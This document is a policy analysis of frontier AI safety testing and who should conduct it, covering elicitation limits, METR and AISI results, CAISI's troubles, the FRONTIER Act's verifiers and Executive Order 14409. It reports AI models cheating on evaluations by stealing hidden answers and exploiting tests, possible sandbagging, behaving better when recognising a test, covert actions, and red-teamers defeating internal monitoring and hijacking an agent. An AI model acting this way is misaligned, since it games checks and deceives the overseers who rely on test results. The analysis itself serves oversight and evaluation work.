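Running 300 attempts is easy for short tasks, but 300 attempts at The Last Ones, at up to 100 million tokens each, could use 30 billion tokens. More attempts also reduce only the uncertainty due to luck. If the simulated network is easier than real ones, running more attempts won't correct the resulting error.

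### Novices in a laboratory

The best public test for biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A random half could use the internet but no AI tools. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, so the trial tested the models' ability and not their safeguards.

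Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

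Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI therefore did not help on the main measure. But because so few people succeeded, its true effect could be anything from greatly reducing the success rate to making it about 2.6 times as high.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. The trial is strong evidence against an effect that large, but weak evidence against a smaller one, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance would take more than 300 people in each group.

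Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model combining the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main one because the researchers chose it after the data were in, but like the intermediate steps, it also suggests a benefit.

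The trial also shows how hard it is for novices to draw out a model's capabilities. Participants got four hours of training in using AI. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A determined attacker might put far more effort into learning to use the models. The models have also improved. GPT-5 became available only six weeks into the trial, and developers have since replaced every model used in it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

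AISI found a much larger effect on planning. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible if AI makes planning much easier but helps much less with working by hand. However, Transformer also reports that novices in AISI's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which fits less well with the Boston trial. AISI's report draws on tests of more than 30 systems, but outsiders can examine the Boston trial's design in much more detail.

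### How a company decides that a threshold is crossed

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give substantial help in making known weapons, and CB-2 if it can do so for new ones. The company treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2, so Opus 5.5 could not fully replace scarce human expertise. Opus 5.5 therefore got the same biological safeguards as the recent Fable models.

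Comparing each model with the last is efficient, but small differences can add up to cross a threshold unnoticed. Anthropic called the decision on Mythos 5 in June "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic gave teams of experts 16 hours to work on difficult scientific scenarios. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

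The first two figures show that the model helps a great deal, while the third shows that this help has not yet produced a workable plan. Whether the model is near the threshold depends on which figure counts, as Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary that quotes these results. He agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. He thinks companies collect a lot of data and then decide by feel.

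One argument for using judgment instead of a fixed score is that a fixed score encourages developers to train for the test. Another is that a plan rated 4 for feasibility is not obviously more dangerous than one rated 3. But a company can use judgment and still commit in advance. It could announce before testing that a plan rated above 5 by independent experts will trigger its strictest safeguards, unless it publishes its reasons for an exception.

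Companies sometimes find that a model has crossed a threshold. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk, but none High for AI self-improvement. By November, according to OpenAI's report as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for self-improvement and Critical, the top level, for hacking. OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. Crossing a threshold often changes the conditions of a release without preventing it.

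Officials will find it hard to rank models using different companies' reports. Even when companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*. A common reporting format would fix part of this without requiring companies to run the same tests.

### When testers get too little out of a model

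Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. For example, AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in its collection of shorter hacking tasks, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. With no limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a regulator who wants to know the worst a model could do needs the result without it. Performance on The Last Ones was still improving when the attempts reached 100 million tokens, so even that result is only a lower bound. Testers can show this by publishing a curve of performance against token budget. A curve that has flattened out is much better evidence of a real limit on the model's ability than a single low score.

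A model might also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than before on OpenAI's biology tests for the High threshold, though slightly better overall on those for the Critical threshold. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging, though more from general concern than direct evidence. Scores also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the prompt.

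One remedy is to train the model briefly on examples of the task. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models that hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. The result is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the hidden behavior themselves, and the method might work less well on a model that resisted training. It also requires more access than an ordinary customer has. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited written reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual guardrails, but METR does not mention retraining it this way.

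### Models that recognize a test

Tests of a model's tendencies can underestimate bad behavior, because a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Similarly, a police officer who measures only the speed of drivers who have seen the police car will underestimate speeding.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to include this recognition, and more common when they removed it. Some of the apparent improvement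 may therefore have come from the model recognizing that it might be in a test.

Newer models recognize tests more often. During automated audits, Anthropic examines its models' internal activity to score whether a model treats the situation as a test and lets this influence a real choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). OpenAI also reported more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

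Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon recognizes tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, although the evidence on how this affects its behavior is mixed. He quotes reasoning in which Argon rejects tampering with a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but its reason would not apply if no researcher were watching.

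How badly test recognition distorts results depends on how often the model recognizes a test. A model might misbehave in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, which is still a useful warning. If it recognizes 19 out of 20, they will measure 0.05%, and 1,000 runs will more likely than not show no misbehavior.

cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognizes tests but says almost nothing about how much this changes its behavior. There are ways to find out. Testers can copy real tasks closely, so that the model has fewer clues, and compare its behavior there with its behavior in obvious tests. Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognizing a test and see whether misbehavior increases. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 already had a section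 on this, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Suppression is an imperfect method, because it may disturb other parts of the model's thinking, but a large change in behavior would be a clear reason to distrust the original results.

Tests of ability are less vulnerable to a model recognizing that it is being tested. A model that knows it is taking a hacking test still has to be able to hack to pass, so the result is misleading only if the model holds back.

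### When the hard tasks run out

METR measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert. It tests a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length. In simplified form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model would be expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, and most models finish much faster than people do.

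Estimating h requires tasks that the model fails. If the model solves nearly everything, the curve barely drops over the range of task lengths tested, and the point where it reaches one half is a guess. The test suite that METR introduced in January had 228 tasks, but METR (2026) counted only 31 of them as eight hours or longer. By February, METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. Since May, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable.

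METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into this limit. A second problem was that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it submitted intermediate work that included an exploit to reveal the hidden tests.

The result depended almost entirely on how these attempts were counted. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a range from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR (2026) does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

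None of the three rules is fully correct. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the assigned work, so counting the attempt as a success would overstate its programming skill. But breaking into the test demonstrates hacking skill, and counting the attempt as a failure hides an ability that a safety test should look for. The sensible course is to publish all the estimates, as METR did, and to treat cheating as a finding in its own right.

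METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that no model will suddenly leap ahead of that trend, which is one of the things a test before release is supposed to check.

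Testers can write longer tasks, but each one is expensive because experts must spend days completing it to establish how long it takes. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. It plans to build harder test networks with active monitoring and real-time defense, on which even strong models should fail for some time. These networks would make the tests a useful measure again and address the objection that the current ones are too easy.

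### Looking beyond the model

METR also concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behavior that OpenAI would probably detect more serious problems, such as a systematic effort by the model to gain power. The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI then shared with METR.

By the same reasoning, a much better-behaved successor model could be concerning. It might have better values, or training might have taught it to avoid detection. Either case would look the same in a test before release, and METR thinks that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

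METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes assessing the developer as well as the model. The assessment would cover things that a model's test score doesn't show: what can be learned from internal incidents, whether training could be hiding worse behavior, whether agents inside the company could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

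In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. An ordinary test of a model would have missed these weaknesses because they were in the company's systems.

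Anthropic used to rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as very low, but incidents had led it to raise that rating to low by the time it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models. But evidence from incidents often arrives after something has gone wrong. Deeper assessments take longer than a test of one model, and so far they have depended on companies volunteering.

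### What may a regulator infer from a pass or a fail?

A model fails a safety test if it shows the dangerous ability or behavior that testers were looking for. For tests of ability, a fail is much stronger evidence than a pass. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions, no matter how many other attempts were unsuccessful. A regulator still has to check that the success was not a scoring error and that the task resembles the feared harm. For example, Mythos Preview's three successes justified AISI's warning to organizations with weak security, but would not have justified a claim that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

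Passing a safety test supports only the claim that this version of the model, with these tools and this budget, probably succeeds at the tested task less often than some stated rate. The claim is fairly strong if testers made hundreds of attempts, trained the model on similar tasks and saw its performance level off. If they made only ten attempts with a basic setup, a pass provides almost no reassurance.

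Developers can fix a weak safeguard more easily than they can remove a dangerous ability. If testers find a jailbreak, the developer can often block it and invite them to try again, so a failed test may delay a release by days rather than prevent it. A pass means that a certain number of skilled testers couldn't get past the safeguards in a certain number of hours, and attackers will have more time after release. For open-weight models, a pass gives little assurance because users can remove the safeguards.

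Regulators can currently learn the least from a pass on a test of how a model tends to behave, because a model that recognizes the test may behave differently elsewhere. A fail shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in ordinary use, where the instructions and incentives are different. Incident records and monitoring from internal use are better evidence of how common it is than more tests, if the company has reviewed them.

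A regulator who receives a test report that shows no problems should therefore ask which version of the model was tested, how many attempts the testers made, whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out, and how often the model recognized that it was being tested. A developer that has tested seriously will already have most of these answers, so requiring them would add little work.

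## Who should do the testing?

A regulator can rely on a test report only if the testers had the skill to find a problem, enough access to the model, and no reason to hide what they found. None of the four main candidates meets all three conditions.

| Tester | Expertise | Access | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best on its own models | Complete | None, because a bad result delays its own product | Publishes what it chooses |
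| Civilian agency, such as CAISI | Good, but limited by a small budget | By voluntary agreement | Independent of industry, less so of the White House | Can publish, but stopped in 2026 |
| Intelligence agency, such as the NSA | Best on hacking | Voluntary under Executive Order 14409 | Independent of industry, but may want a model's abilities for itself | Mostly classified |
| Private auditor | Strong in a few small groups | Whatever the developer or the law allows | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Can publish, with redactions |

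Developers will do most of the testing whatever the law says. They can test a model every day during training, and nobody knows better how to get the best performance out of it. But they also judge the results. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI automating its own research, based partly on a survey about use of its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR wrote that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-judged answers to such questions. The conclusion may still have been right, but Anthropic's own staff had accepted an argument that outside readers found weak.

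### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up in November 2023 after President Biden's executive order on AI. The institute had more than 200 partners among universities, companies and allied governments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it published the results of tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which it ran with its British counterpart, AISI.

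FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported in June 2025 that the administration had removed "safety" from the institute's name but left its role much the same. The renamed center was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It was also told to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of US technology, which fits poorly with its role as a neutral tester.

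The center did useful work under its new name. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's staff combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, and could then take control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The same month, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models tested. That finding suited the administration, so its publication is weak evidence that CAISI could have published an equally bad result for a US company.

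The center's position weakened quickly in 2026. In April, the White House asked its new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and the White House told it to take the announcement down. In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. These accounts come from unnamed people cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials blamed the April dismissal on the administration's feud with Anthropic. Others thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

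The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood his appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but by early November CAISI still had only an acting head, NIST's director Arvind Raman.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. At $10 per million tokens, having one model attempt AISI's simulated network attack 300 times could cost $300,000, or 3% of CAISI's yearly budget. Developers can supply the tokens for free, but the tester then depends on their goodwill.

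### An informal line to the White House

Two former officials said in November that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress a finding to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider move toward treating model safety as a matter of national security, which would leave decisions to the executive branch and keep the reasons secret.

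Others think the arrangement could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing center is not much use if nobody listens to it, and a warning about a dangerous model might need to reach the president within hours.

CAISI's experience earlier in 2026 fits the critics' reading better. White House officials had already removed a director, withdrawn an announcement and stopped publication, and none of this brought the center a larger budget. A report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers, but that risk would justify redacting technical details, not ending publication altogether. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for Congress to find out who changed a finding, because no law or published order sets out who may do so.

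### Putting CAISI into law

On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill from Obernolte that would give CAISI a basis in statute, so that a president could no longer abolish it by order. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he did not yet know the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.

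The larger sum would give CAISI a bigger budget than its British counterpart, which now spends about $80 million a year. More money alone would not protect the center's findings, but Congress could do so by giving the director a fixed term and requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation and explain any redactions.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would have NIST lead the testing of frontier models. NIST has a long record of measuring technology without regulating it. In July 2026 it unveiled its AI Technology Evaluation platform, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). If the data stay private, developers cannot train their models on the test questions. But as long as CAISI belongs to NIST, a law that puts NIST in charge needs the same protections against political pressure.

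### The NSA and a second opinion

The NSA has advantages in testing models for hacking ability. Its staff break into foreign networks, know of undisclosed software flaws, and work in buildings designed to protect secrets. It is less well placed to judge whether a model helps with biology or evades its developer's control.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it may want to use a model's hacking ability against foreign targets. It faced a similar conflict over a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it kept secret for years while it had a tool to exploit it. The tool leaked, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers around the world, including those of British hospitals.

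Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the standards for the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). No outsider with the right technical knowledge can catch a mistake. The paper proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centers to check the evaluation standards. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run organizations that do long-term research for the government. They already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for income. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

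The added review would take time and money, though less if a center checks the benchmark once and after each major change instead of every time a company submits a model. A bigger weakness is that the Defense Department would be paying for a review of one of its own agencies, the NSA, so the centers would be independent of the developers but not of the department. An Energy Department laboratory could give a more independent second opinion. Outsiders would still have to trust the result unless the government at least published whether the reviewers agreed with the threshold.

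### Licensed private verifiers

The government has tried dividing the work with a private tester. In February 2025 the AI Safety Institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. Scale would run the tests, and developers could choose whether to share the results with the government, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. The company argued that this would spare governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. Four months later Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale.

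The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) would face stricter rules. To get a license, an applicant would send the new Under Secretary of Commerce a plan covering its test methods, how it would keep them current, how it would make developers correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding that the applicant had shown its independence from the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate.

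A very large developer would have to give the IVO it hired access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The developer could impose confidentiality rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect business secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The IVO would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would prevent the developer from negotiating changes before officials see the first version.

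If the IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The deadline runs from that determination, so a hesitant IVO could spend weeks deciding whether the danger was imminent. If the IVO concluded only that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report.

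The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete or a change compromised its independence. The last rule would cover a change like Meta's purchase of half of Scale. An IVO could also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems.

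The other incentives are weaker. The bill would protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, since a small nonprofit could hardly insure against a billion-dollar loss. But Section 5 of the House bill sets no fine for an IVO that lies in a report, although it fines developers for doing so.

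Much depends on whether enough organizations apply for licenses. Very large developers would not have to use an IVO until a year after the first IVO with spare capacity was licensed, so the requirement would never take effect if no organization qualified. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

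### Evaluators inside the companies

Short visits limit what even a skilled outsider can learn. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers initially got two days at OpenAI, and eventually six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

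In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. On October 15 Anthropic announced that six METR researchers also had company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance but cannot veto publication. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

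So far, METR is the only evaluator with all of these rights. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier can publish freely but see less, and those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. METR also separates its teams so that its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team finds, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

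Anthropic compares its program for independent researchers to having government examiners work inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while Anthropic can end its program at any time.

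On November 16, OpenAI announced a safety agreement with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see some of what OpenAI's researchers see, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The behavior behind the July breach began during reinforcement learning.

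OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's for METR. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can often approve each member of an outside team and choose which staff the team may interview, and METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

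*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of groups but concludes that the program does not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems right. In the spring of 2026, the team with the important information gave warnings that never reached OpenAI's leaders, and a visitor who can interview only people on an approved list could easily miss such a team. A legal right of access like the one in the FRONTIER Act would make such lists much harder to justify.

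### Who pays the verifier, and who chooses it?

Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would "retain" its own IVO, so the company would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. An IVO that loses a client after a harsh report loses income, and other IVOs will see that happen. The bill bans tying a yearly auditor's fee to the result, but the ban does not cover IVOs. The bill leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations.

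The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers checked a random sample of the measurements by repeating them. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned more.

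Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but independent checks found that 59% did. Many auditors reported a figure just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limits. The same auditors reported more honestly under the new rules, so the difference did not come from hiring better people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. Gujarat made random assignment part of its audit rules in 2015.

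The trial is strong evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked. It cannot show how much each change mattered, because plants in the new system got all the changes together. It is also an imperfect guide to AI. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could disagree about that. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign among hundreds of plants, whereas very few groups can assess a frontier model, and METR already works with most of the leading developers.

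Those groups may have more to lose from a dishonest report than a small engineering firm in Gujarat did. According to its *Featured Research*, METR refuses payment for its evaluations, although it accepts access and free tokens. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it employee-level access in October. This is encouraging, but it is only one case.

Accenture is a harder case. It might do excellent work, but it would probably struggle to show independence from the AI industry under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

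Audits can be useful even when the audited company pays for them. US companies hire the accountants who audit their books, and Congress kept that arrangement after Enron collapsed, though in 2002 it created a board to inspect the auditors' work. The FRONTIER Act has the beginnings of a similar check, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. But the bill does not require a different IVO to do it, so the first one could be checking its own work.

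Congress could fix that with one sentence of legislation. It could also require very large developers to pay into a common fund, as large developers already would for registration, and let the government assign the verifiers. But officials could then pick a verifier to get an easy result for a favored company or a harsh one for a company out of favor, as some officials suspected Anthropic was in April. A random draw among qualified IVOs, repeated every few years, would take the choice away from both the developer and the White House. The draw would do little at first, with only two or three IVOs, but even then an IVO would not lose its income for writing a harsh report.

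## Should government review before release be mandatory?

No statute requires developers to let the government examine a frontier model before release, but several developers do so voluntarily. Making review mandatory might change less than it seems to, because companies have not always had much choice about taking part in the voluntary review.

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Section 3 of the order gave federal agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to build the classified benchmark of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework around it. According to the White House text, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access to the model and help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive it early.

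The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". News reports, including the summary of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe this as a review before public release. The difference matters when a company gives partners the model before the public. If partners are due to receive it on October 1 and the public on November 1, the government's access can begin on September 1, two months before the public launch.

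Thirty days is a maximum, and the order does not require a developer to wait for the result. A developer may also release a model without ever asking for a designation. The order covers only cyber capability, and it states that nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed 90 days for review. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the signing in late May after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks campaigned against the draft. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the US lead over China. Both versions ruled out licensing, so the main concession in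 the signed order was the shorter review.

### How has the government used the review?

The government began holding models back before the framework existed. In late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing The Information, reports that Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman publicly called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked the government choosing his customers.

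The restricted rollout lasted two weeks. Earlier that month, Anthropic had switched off its two most advanced models for 19 days in response to an export control order, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. It was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. Most of what is known about the framework's use therefore comes from the companies.

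Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he said the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". According to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google said at the end of September that it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reports that a wider release would follow once US agencies and a small group of partners had finished testing.

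So the largest developers cooperate for at least some of their most capable models. Neither company's account includes whether the NSA formally designated the model, what the testers found, or whether the developer changed anything as a result. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviews have made a release safer.

### The White House accord of September 29

The accord relies on the companies to check themselves. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The single page sets out four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). On December 3, administration officials and the companies set dates for the four layers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

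| Layer | What the companies promised | Date | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for monitoring models, including for unauthorized access to other systems | December 31, 2026 | Agreed |
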